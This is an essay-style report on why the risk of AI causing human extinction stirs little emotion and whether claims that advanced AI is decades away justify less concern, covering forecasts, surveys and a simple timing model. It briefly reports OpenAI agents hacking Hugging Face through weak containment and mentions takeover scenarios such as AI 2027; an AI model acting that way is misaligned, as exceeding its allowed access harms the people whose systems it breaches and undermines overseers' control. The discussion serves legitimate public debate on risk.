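# Why the Risks of AI May Provoke Little Emotion, and What Being Told "There Is Plenty of Time" Does to Concern

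## The claim that people do not feel the danger of AI

In June 2016, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris gave a talk at the TEDSummit conference titled *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* It was about superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than any person. He started from three assumptions: intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, people will keep improving their machines, and humans are nowhere near the upper limit of possible intelligence. He argued that anyone who accepts all three must expect people to build machines that could one day harm humans as builders harm ants, without hatred or qualms.

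Harris first complained that people do not feel the danger of AI. He asked his listeners to suppose he had convinced them that a global famine was likely and that their grandchildren would live through it. None of them, he said, would think the talk had been interesting. "Famine isn't fun," he said, whereas "death by science fiction" is, and he expected most of the audience to find his own scenario rather cool. He said he had the same problem: "I am unable to marshal this response, and I'm giving this talk."

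Later Harris turned to AI researchers who try to be reassuring. The reason they most often gave for not worrying was that such machines were 50 or 100 years off, and one had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Harris called this reasoning a non sequitur, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build the machines safely. Borrowing an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he said people would feel more urgency if an alien civilisation wrote to say it would arrive in 50 years than they feel about AI. He implied that talk of distant dates helps to keep people calm, but he offered no evidence for that.

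Sam Harris still held this view ten years after his 2016 talk. In an April 2026 episode of his podcast, Making Sense, he said that people faced a "barrier to internalizing" examples of AI misbehaviour. He said that stories of rogue AI get laughs, whereas someone who learns that radioactive waste has contaminated their land finds nothing fun in the news. His guest, the technology ethicist Tristan Harris, recalled that he had not taken the risk seriously around 2015 because AI was nowhere near having the necessary abilities. This is one man's memory, but it is an example of a distant date reducing concern, an effect the 2016 talk only implied.

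In this report, a "timing reassurance" is a statement that advanced AI is far enough away that concern about it can wait. Each one relies on a timeline, a forecast of when AI with some stated ability will exist. A good timeline gives probabilities for a range of years, though writers often shorten it to a single date. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports a timeline from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that in November 2026 expected an AI able to match the staff of an AI lab to arrive in 2027.

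Forecasts about AI depend heavily on which ability the forecaster has in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. This definition is loose enough that some people think AGI has already arrived. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is stricter. In AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, it means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Psychologists use the word affect for a positive or negative feeling about something, as distinct from a judgement about it. Harris's complaint is about affect, because he himself is convinced that AI is dangerous but does not feel the danger.

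### Five meanings of a muted response

Someone who calls the response to AI muted may mean that few people believe the danger is real, or that people feel little fear of it, rank it below other issues, do nothing about it, or ask little of their governments. These need separate measurements, because a person can, for example, believe the danger is real but feel little fear of it.

Harris scores high on belief and, by his own account, low on fear, yet he acted, at least by giving the talk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Wennerberg complains that Hubinger announced this in the tone of a fun little factoid, but tone is a poor guide to what a writer feels. It is also hard to say whether Hubinger scores high or low on action, because he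 works on safety at a company that builds the technology, and people disagree about whether such work reduces the danger or speeds it up.

The founders of the AI companies are a starker case. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, an interview with Mounk, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby recounts that two of DeepMind's founders met at a lecture on safety, that Elon Musk and Sam Altman planned OpenAI in 2015 as a safer alternative to DeepMind, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough. They all believed strongly that AI was dangerous, and Musk said he was terrified of it, yet they all went on to build it. Mallaby attributes this to an ordinary human willingness to accept technological risk.

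Commentators most often notice a gap between what the public believes about AI and how it behaves. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them helpful. These answers are consistent, because a chatbot can be useful even if its successors are deadly, and one user who gives it up does not reduce the danger. In *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, Oliver (2026) similarly infers calm from behaviour when he travels about London and sees people reading books. But people reading on a train may not be calm, since some people read there while waiting for biopsy results.

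People can agree that a risk should be a priority without ranking it above other problems. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard. It asked them separately how probable an AI catastrophe was, how confident they were in that answer, and whether the risk should be a global priority. Shifts in probability and in confidence were only loosely correlated (r = 0.29). After the talk, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority, but agreeing didn't require them to choose between problems, and the same person could say this about a dozen others. Only a question that made them rank AI against other problems would show how much priority they give it.

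Demand for policy has causes other than fear. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that awareness of AI did not lead directly to support for legal regulation, which depended largely on whether people thought current policy went far enough. People may therefore want strict AI laws without feeling afraid, just as they want building codes without worrying that a roof will collapse. Frightened people may also ask for nothing more if they trust the existing rules.

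### Measuring fear against the stakes

A response can only be muted relative to something, and the usual yardstick is expected deaths: the number of people who would die, multiplied by the probability. The world has about 8 billion people, so a 1% chance of killing everyone comes to

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths.

The figure of 80 million deaths is an average over possibilities. AI kills nobody in 99 cases out of 100 and everybody in the remaining one. The figure also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

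The expected number of deaths is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes two forecasts. A group of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts gave a 0.38% chance of extinction caused by AI by the end of the century. Nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200. At today's population, the first forecast implies about 30 million expected deaths and the second at least 1.2 billion, taking "most" to mean just over half. The forecasts cover different events and periods, but with a fortyfold gap in expected deaths, people could easily disagree about what would count as a muted response.

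Economists can put a monetary value on reducing such a risk. American regulators generally value a statistical life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of one death is worth $100,000. The economist Charles Jones explained to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that this is more than the country's annual output per head, which is around $86,000. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) writes that if the danger falls within the next two decades, it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how much the spending achieves. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. The $10 million figure is open to dispute, but anyone who accepts it can estimate roughly how far a government's spending falls short.

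There is no fixed rate for converting the size of a danger into an amount of fear. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object merits it, and a fitting emotion has to be in proportion. Someone only slightly ashamed of something very shameful has got something wrong. But an emotion typically involves a representation of its object, bodily feelings, attention and a push to act, and any of these could be out of proportion. Mason's *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* gives the example of Beatrice, who sees that she has committed a grave offence but feels hardly any urge to make amends. Her guilt represents the offence correctly but is still out of proportion. A person who accepts a 10% chance of extinction and feels no pull to do anything about it looks much like Beatrice. Harris differs from her because he sees the danger as grave and acts. He lacks the feeling, and Mason treats the bearing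 of feeling on fit as an open question. Mason also allows that a range of strengths may be proportional to the same object.

Fritz's *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety* suggests that the demand for proportion is even harder to meet. He imagines a lottery with 1,000 slips of paper, one with your name on it. If your slip is drawn, you lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Anxiety is clearly fitting here, and some is still fitting with 100,000 slips. But everyone faces bad outcomes that are at least as likely, such as cancer, war and the loss of a job. Fritz concludes that a great deal of anxiety is fitting, and that anyone who felt all of it would do themselves serious harm. If he is right, nearly everyone's response to nearly every danger is muted, so a muted response to AI is not unusual.

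When people say that someone ought to be afraid, they may mean that fear fits the danger, that it would be useful, or that a good person would feel it. Ferguson (2025) distinguishes these claims in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*. The philosopher Hans Jonas made a stronger claim in 1979, when he was thinking mainly of pollution and exhausted resources. He argued that distant technological dangers do not stir fear by themselves, so people have a duty to make themselves afraid by imagining those dangers. Aristotle had already observed that people do not fear what is very far off. Paytas (2021), in *Be not afraid*, defends fearlessness instead, arguing that a fearless person acts on her values more reliably and that fear can be objectionable even when it appraises the danger accurately. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* raises the political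 worry that frightened democracies reach for emergency powers. Two people who agree on the 80 million could therefore still disagree about how afraid to be.

One way round this is to compare AI with another danger, as Harris does with famine. In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing all human life in the next 50 years. He thinks most people would hold off on using it, and he explains their milder reaction to AI by the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the feelings it provokes. Both comparisons share a weakness, because listeners must accept the famine or the 10% chance as given but hear about the danger from AI as a disputed opinion. They may therefore feel less about AI because they are less convinced of the danger. A fair test would compare people's feelings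 about two dangers they consider equally likely and equally bad.

### The sceptic's starting point

If the danger is small or distant, calm is the right response and there is no missing emotion to explain. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan tells Mounk that he puts extinction by AI in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow. He can't rule it out, but he sees no reason to run around worrying about it. He counts biological warfare, and possibly nuclear war, as real risks. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligence.

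A low probability does not quite settle the argument, since even 0.38% of 8 billion is about 30 million people. A sceptic can answer that this figure is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and she thinks forecasts of AI catastrophe vary so widely because nobody knows how likely it is.

People may also stay calm because they think the danger is far off, even if they are certain it will come. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that "We are very far away," and added that an escaped virus worried him more than an escaped AI. Concluding that there is no need to worry yet also requires assuming that waiting does little harm, which Harris denies.

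The public response to AI risk also may not be muted. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, and that AI causes huge social concern because people neither understand it nor feel in control of it. When Anthropic employees spoke publicly about extinction in September 2026, Newport described a "tsunami" of media attention and anxious discussion. Such attention may pass within weeks, but it suggests that people are not indifferent.

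### What each kind of evidence can show

The public record can show who said there was plenty of time, and when, but not that anyone worried less as a result. Surveys cannot settle whether a distant date is a good reason for less concern, which is a question for argument. Laboratory studies of risk can isolate causes, for instance by changing only the number of victims, but the losses in them are mostly hypothetical and seldom involve AI.

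Experiments about AI address the question more directly. SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) summarises three in which political scientists at the University of Zurich gave more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain headlines to read, some about AI catastrophe and others about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised fear of catastrophe, yet participants still worried more about present problems such as bias and job losses. This design can test how a message affects people's answers, but not whether the effect would last through a month of ordinary life.

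Opinion polls reach far more kinds of people, but they record what respondents say when an interviewer has just raised the subject, and a change of wording alone can shift the answers (a framing effect). Surveys of AI researchers show what people close to the technology expect, but their forecasts of dates and odds can be wrong. Only testimony describes what it is like to believe in the danger and feel little. But it comes from the few who choose to speak, and many of them, including Harris, are arguing for a position.

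## What scientists, companies and officials have said about how much time there is

The researcher who compared AI safety to overpopulation on Mars, whom Harris did not name, was Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Since 2014, other scientists, executives and officials have also offered reassurances about how much time there is, making four different claims between them.

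Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and its successor Meta, has argued at one time or another that the danger is decades away, that current methods will not lead to it, that we will see it coming, and that recent progress shows a slowdown. The first claim is about timing, but the second gives no date, since someone might find a better method next year or never. The third means that advanced AI may arrive fairly soon, but that progress will be gradual enough for people to react. The fourth is based on the latest products, so the next release can overturn it.

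### Centuries or decades, 2014 to 2017

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, November 2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told worried readers to relax and called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that machines had learned to pick out pictures of cats without knowing what a cat is, and that a malevolent machine would also need intentions, a deep understanding of people and some way of outmanoeuvring them physically. With spectacular luck, he thought, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within the next 30 years.

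Brooks also cited a review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts and amateurs had made similar predictions, and both tended to expect human-level AI 15 to 25 years from when they were writing. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". That is a fair reading, but it applies to his own estimate of a few hundred years as much as to anyone else's estimate of 20. In its reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) granted that he had dispelled common myths about the current state of AI. But it complained that such exchanges had come to be about people's feelings about the word "AI", and ignored the actual claims of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014.

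In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on Martian overpopulation. He said evil AI might come in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which was so far away that he could see no productive way to work on it. Asked about sentient AI in 40 years, he replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. As evidence, he said that English-Chinese translation systems had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people. He was more worried about jobs than about evil AI.

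Ng shortened the line as he repeated it. In March 2016 he told a conference, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He was still talking of hundreds or thousands of years when he spoke to Stanford GSB (2017).

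Later that year, *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quoted a version of Ng's remark that ended "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". It contrasted this with an open letter in which 116 technology figures asked the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons. Ng's original remark was about machines that turn against people of their own accord. An army can build a weapon that selects its own targets without building a machine of that kind, so his reassurance was now being applied to a much nearer danger.

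LeCun's estimates were shorter from the start. In April 2017 he told the Wall Street Journal that researchers were still decades from matching human intelligence (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*).

### Etzioni's poll of AI fellows

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to replace individual opinions with data. AAAI, a society of AI researchers, sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, an honour for long and significant contributions to the field. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the four answers and the results. Eighty fellows replied, so the percentages convert into small numbers of people:

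| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and MIT Technology Review published his article in September 2016 under a headline saying that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. But the poll had no question about threats. Its most popular answer also had no upper limit, so a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 would have chosen the same answer as one who expected it in 2500.

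One of those 54 fellows was Stuart Russell, whose alien analogy Harris had borrowed a few months earlier. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers and had asked about outcomes. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. Etzioni's dates were consistent with Bostrom's, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents also thought it would take more than 25 years for human-level AI to become 50% likely. Etzioni's poll, they wrote, could have been headlined "75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable."

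Dafoe and Russell also denied that the case for concern had ever depended on advanced AI arriving soon, and Bostrom's book makes the same point. Dafoe and Russell recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Etzioni replied in November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but said he still disagreed on many details. He took a milder position than the headline when he told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more.

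Russell's answer to the poll shows that giving a distant date is not the same as saying there is plenty of time. A later Lawfare essay is another example. It described AGI within three years as unlikely and the delay as valuable because it gave policymakers time to prepare.

### Long timelines get shorter

In May 2019, Brooks wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that he had told the writer Martin Ford to expect AGI in 2200, and that he wished he had said 2300. The average answer among the 18 people in Ford's survey was about 2099. Brooks reasoned that a machine with general human abilities could surely drive, so AGI would take at least as long as driverless cars. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected those to take 30 to 50 years to spread.

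LeCun went the other way. While at Meta he said that human-level AI was at least a decade off, according to Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns*. After OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, he told a panel at Johns Hopkins that AGI was still several years away, though not decades or centuries. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals* presents this as resistance to hype, which it was at the time. But in his 2017 interview he had spoken of decades, and if "several years" meant about 2030, AGI would arrive some 13 years after that interview. His remark to TIME that human-level AI was "not just around the corner" would fit any of these dates.

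Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the same shift across the whole debate. In April 2025 she published *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* in *Rising Tide* (Toner, 2025). The essay's opening, reposted in *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, recalls that people with "short" timelines used to think extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, while those with "long" timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. In 2016 one writer had needed 8,500 words to defend a better than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

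By 2025, 20 years counted as a long timeline. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as a good example of someone with long timelines, and his median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. At the short end, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2030 at the latest.

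Toner's observation holds for people who follow AI closely, but may not hold for many other people. According to a commenter on the repost, a room of computational physicists laughed when they were recently asked whether AI might soon replace them, and one said "not in our lifetimes".

### August 2025: officials declare the forecasts wrong

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to high expectations, and many users found it disappointing. In January the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was saying that the term was not useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*).

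Two days after the release David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He meant predictions that one leading model would improve itself, leave the rest behind and become a superintelligence. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the leading models were clustering around similar scores and their makers kept overtaking one another. He granted that progress was strong, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his warning that "this could change". Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser, was less careful, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

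Sacks had evidence against one scenario, in which a single company gets far ahead of the others. Five companies at about the same level can still reach AGI, and competition may get them there sooner. Krishnan's claim was broader and had less evidence to support it. A weak product can refute a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2025, but it provides little evidence about 2028. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* also objected that capabilities were still advancing fast and that OpenAI had bigger models on the way. On this account, the company had given a famous name to a modest improvement.

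If there was a slowdown, it did not last. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had completed with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, had already changed his tone. On a podcast released on 7 November he predicted that Democrats would use AI laws to build a censorship regime "infinitely more powerful because we're talking about superintelligence here", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). He had also opposed centralised control in August 2025, when he welcomed competition partly because it prevented such control, but 15 months later he feared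 it because of superintelligence.

### Who still says there is time

American officials and executives who played down the danger in 2026 seldom gave a date. In June Sacks compared AI to climate change as an "imminent catastrophe" with very little evidence behind it, and said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that he was open to evidence of an actual problem. This is a form of "we will see it coming", because it assumes the evidence will arrive while there is still time to act. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, told Washington in July that the feared future was "science fiction".

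In September, prominent researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Sacks then said that concern was "becoming a panic", but he argued in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that companies could manage the risks and should stand aside if they couldn't. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise said that the companies must own their risks, and neither man said that the danger was far off. Bessent also announced that the United States would propose a system with China for warning of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

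LeCun still thinks there is time, and he now argues this mostly from the limits of current methods. In an April 2026 talk reported by Brown University (2026), he dismissed the industry's bet that large language models would reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". He repeated the point in Paris on 16 September, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), which describes his alternative, a system that builds an internal model of the physical world. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to pursue this approach, which gives him a commercial interest in the failure of large language models. The funding also weakens his reassurance, because if he is right about the way forward, people with a great deal of money are already working on it.

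In Seoul on 12 October, Yann LeCun said that AI develops step by step in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Some years earlier, Etzioni had offered a more testable version of this idea, with a list of warning signs that he likened to canaries in a coal mine, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors.

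The abilities on any such list may arrive in an unexpected order. LeCun himself gave an example when he answered Musk in November: "We have superintelligence but we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", meaning a car that can drive anywhere without help. He meant this as mockery, and it is a reasonable point about how uneven AI's abilities are. But it also means that someone waiting for the cars would have seen the Riemann proof first. An AI can also do damage without being able to drive. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview with Forlini (2026), LeCun blamed the incident on badly designed containment.

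Brooks makes the most specific predictions of those who remain. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* lists the ones still open, including that no robot will be as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and that none will understand people as a six-year-old does before 2050. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, predicted only that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

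### Dated predictions and what happened

On 1 January 2018, Brooks also published dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up well and were if anything a little too optimistic. He had predicted, for instance, that driverless taxis would not be running in ten large American cities before 2025. Waymo, the leading operator, had reached five in 2025 and planned to have ten in 2026.

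This success is limited evidence about AI risk for two reasons. Many of his predictions are only that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they are correct however long after that year it happens. His best results also concern machines that move in the physical world, whereas the alarms of 2026 were mostly about software. He correctly predicted that something big would follow deep learning between 2023 and 2027, but he admits he did not foresee that it would be large language models.

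Musk is the standard example of the opposite error. In 2015 he predicted complete autonomy for Tesla cars by 2017. In 2016 he promised a driverless trip from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 he said people would be able to sleep in their Teslas in about two years. In 2019 he expected that within a year a million cars on the road would need no attention from the driver. As of mid-2026, according to Brooks, Tesla's "driverless" taxis still had a human at the wheel or following in another car.

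Failed forecasts about AI itself are fewer, partly because many of their dates have not yet passed. In a survey at a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37% of respondents expected it in five to ten years, a period that ends in 2028. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which did not happen. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and soon kills everyone. Vice President Vance had mentioned it. When one of its creators moved the date later, Marcus told readers in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that they could rest more easily. He described Krishnan as furious at having been misled. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has since moved the date earlier, to 2027.

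Critics used such misses against the forecasters. Brooks cited the slipping dates for driverless cars when he argued that AGI was far off, although most AGI forecasters had never promised driverless cars. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* notes that the forecasting site Metaculus moved its AGI date from 2030 to 2033 within a year. It accepts that a single adjustment may be reasonable, but treats repeated ones as a reason to rethink the whole forecast. The reactions of Marcus and Krishnan don't show that anyone who once believed the forecasters stopped doing so, because Marcus had attacked *AI 2027* when it first appeared and Krishnan had already called imminent AGI disproved.

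The comparison is also biased against short forecasts, because they can fail while people still remember them. Only an early arrival could refute Ng's "hundreds of years" before the 22nd century. On the other side, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, recalls that the New York Times predicted powered flight would take a million years, about two months before the Wright brothers flew. Stories like this and Rutherford's show that confident experts can be badly wrong about how far off a technology is. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because people rarely retell the cases in which the sceptic was right.

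There is no record of how listeners took any of these statements. *Transformer* predicted in 2025 that, after GPT-5, conversations about preparing for transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and society on a very large scale) would "seem less urgent". A year later Sacks complained of a panic. The reassurances of August 2025 may have calmed people until worse news came, or may only have slowed a rise in concern. It is just as possible that hardly anyone outside the industry noticed them. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to give the reassurance to some people, withhold it from others and compare how worried they were.

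## Whether more time is a good reason for less concern

Whether timing reassurances should make people less concerned is a separate question from whether they do, and it depends on an argument that speakers rarely give in full:

1. Advanced AI, and any danger from it, is a long way off.
2. People can deal with a distant danger later, when it is closer.
3. So concern about AI now is misplaced.

Most people who say there is plenty of time say only that the danger is distant, and leave listeners to assume that it can therefore wait. The argument that it can wait is mainly about effort rather than fear, since dealing with a danger later means doing the work later.

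### Harris's reply and Russell's aliens

Harris disputes the assumption that the danger can wait, replying that nobody knows how long it will take to make AI safe. His argument does not require AI to be near, because he thinks any steady progress will eventually produce it. He also showed his audience 50 years as 600 months to make the span look short.

Harris overstated his case when he called the appeal to time a "total non sequitur". If distant dangers can wait, it does follow that more time is a reason for less concern. But anyone who admits they don't know how long safety work will take can't be confident that 50 years is enough, even though it might take only five and their uncertainty isn't evidence that it will take more than 50.

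He also said that people seem to have only one chance to get the initial conditions right with a machine that can change itself. If so, they must finish preparing before the machine arrives. If they could instead learn from early failures, preparing late would be harmful but not fatal.

Russell's alien comparison illustrates why more time isn't a good reason for less concern, without any claim about how hard safety is. He used it in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a May 2014 article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The aliens write "We'll arrive in a few decades," and humanity tells them to call when they get here. In a later version from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, recounted in Time's *Stuart Russell*, the aliens give 30 to 50 years' notice and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of office. The joke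 works because hardly anyone thinks a long wait would justify ignoring the message.

The comparison between the aliens and superintelligence is loose. The aliens already exist, they have said they are coming, and nothing people do will change the date. Superintelligence does not exist yet, experts disagree about whether it ever will, and the people building it could slow down or stop. They can also study each system as they make it. A closer match would be a message saying "We may come in 50 years, or in 10, or never." Reasonable people would disagree about how much other work to set aside for that, but few would ignore the message. The story shows that a distant date alone is no reason to do nothing, but it does not show what to do.

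### Time to arrival and time to prepare

Both replies compare two lengths of time. Let T be the number of years until the dangerous AI arrives, L the number of years that preparation needs, and d the number of years people wait before starting. Preparation is late if

L + d > T.

A speaker who says that AI is 50 years off has estimated only T, the time until it arrives, and not L, the time needed to prepare for it. If L is 20 years, people can wait 30 years before they start preparing, but if L is 60 years, they are already late.

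Nobody knows T, so the calculation needs probabilities. Suppose, as an invented example, that preparation takes 10 years, and that AI has a 30% chance of arriving within 10 years and a 45% chance of arriving within 15. People who start today have a 30% chance of being late. If they wait five years, they finish in year 15 and the chance rises to 45%. The increase of 15 percentage points is the probability that AI arrives between year 10 and year 15.

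The reassurance would be sound if the numbers were different. If AI could not possibly arrive for 40 years and preparation took 10, people could wait 30 years at no extra risk. Ng's "hundreds of years" would leave time for almost any programme of work, provided he could be sure of it. Whether it is safe to wait depends on the earliest date at which AI has a serious chance of arriving, and speakers rarely give that date.

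They usually give something closer to a median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not. A median says little about the chance of an early arrival. Here are two invented forecasters who share a median of 20 years:

| Forecaster | Chance within 10 years | Within 15 years | Within 20 years | Added risk from waiting 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 45% | 50% | 15 points |
| B | 1% | 5% | 50% | 4 points |

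A and B would both say "about 20 years" if asked for a single date, but A's probability of arrival within a decade is 30 times B's. Etzioni's poll has the same problem. A fellow who chose "more than 25 years" might have put the chance of an earlier arrival at 2% or at 40%, and the poll could not record which.

Even a careful writer can overlook the chance that human-level AI arrives early. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord cited a survey of 174 experts. Their median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. Ord took this to mean that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. But an even chance by 2040 puts half of the probability before that date.

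The same reasoning appears in cryptography. Large quantum computers would break much of the encryption now in use. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Michele Mosca (2015) argued that organisations must replace that encryption before anyone builds such a machine, and even sooner where data must stay secret for a long time. In the terms used here, a medical record that must stay private for 20 years adds 20 to L. Starting early is easier to justify in cryptography, however, because Mosca could already point to workable replacements, so the work was less likely to be wasted. People preparing for superintelligence have no agreed list of measures to take.

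### Experts who said it could not be done

The claim that advanced AI is far off rests largely on expert opinion, and critics often answer it by citing experts who were wrong. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) answered Brooks by citing Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy. In a passage reproduced on LessWrong, he wrote that a breakthrough may sometimes follow an authoritative denial within hours, rather than the centuries Brooks suggested.

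Rutherford's remark was narrower than the anecdote suggests. He made it at a British Association meeting in Leicester, while opening a discussion that Nature covered in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933). According to the Times report quoted in the physics blog Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he was discussing a new accelerator that fired protons at atoms, and he said that on average nobody could expect to obtain energy "in this way". He then made the remark about moonshine. Two days later, a cable in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), omitted the qualification and reported that experiments had proved the hopes of releasing atomic energy to be moonshine.

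Rutherford was right about proton beams, but Szilard's chain reaction used neutrons, which enter a nucleus easily because they have no electric charge. So an expert may be right that the current method will fail and still be a poor guide to whether the goal is near, because somebody may think of another method the next day. This is more of a problem for LeCun's argument about the limits of large language models than for a forecast that allows for new methods.

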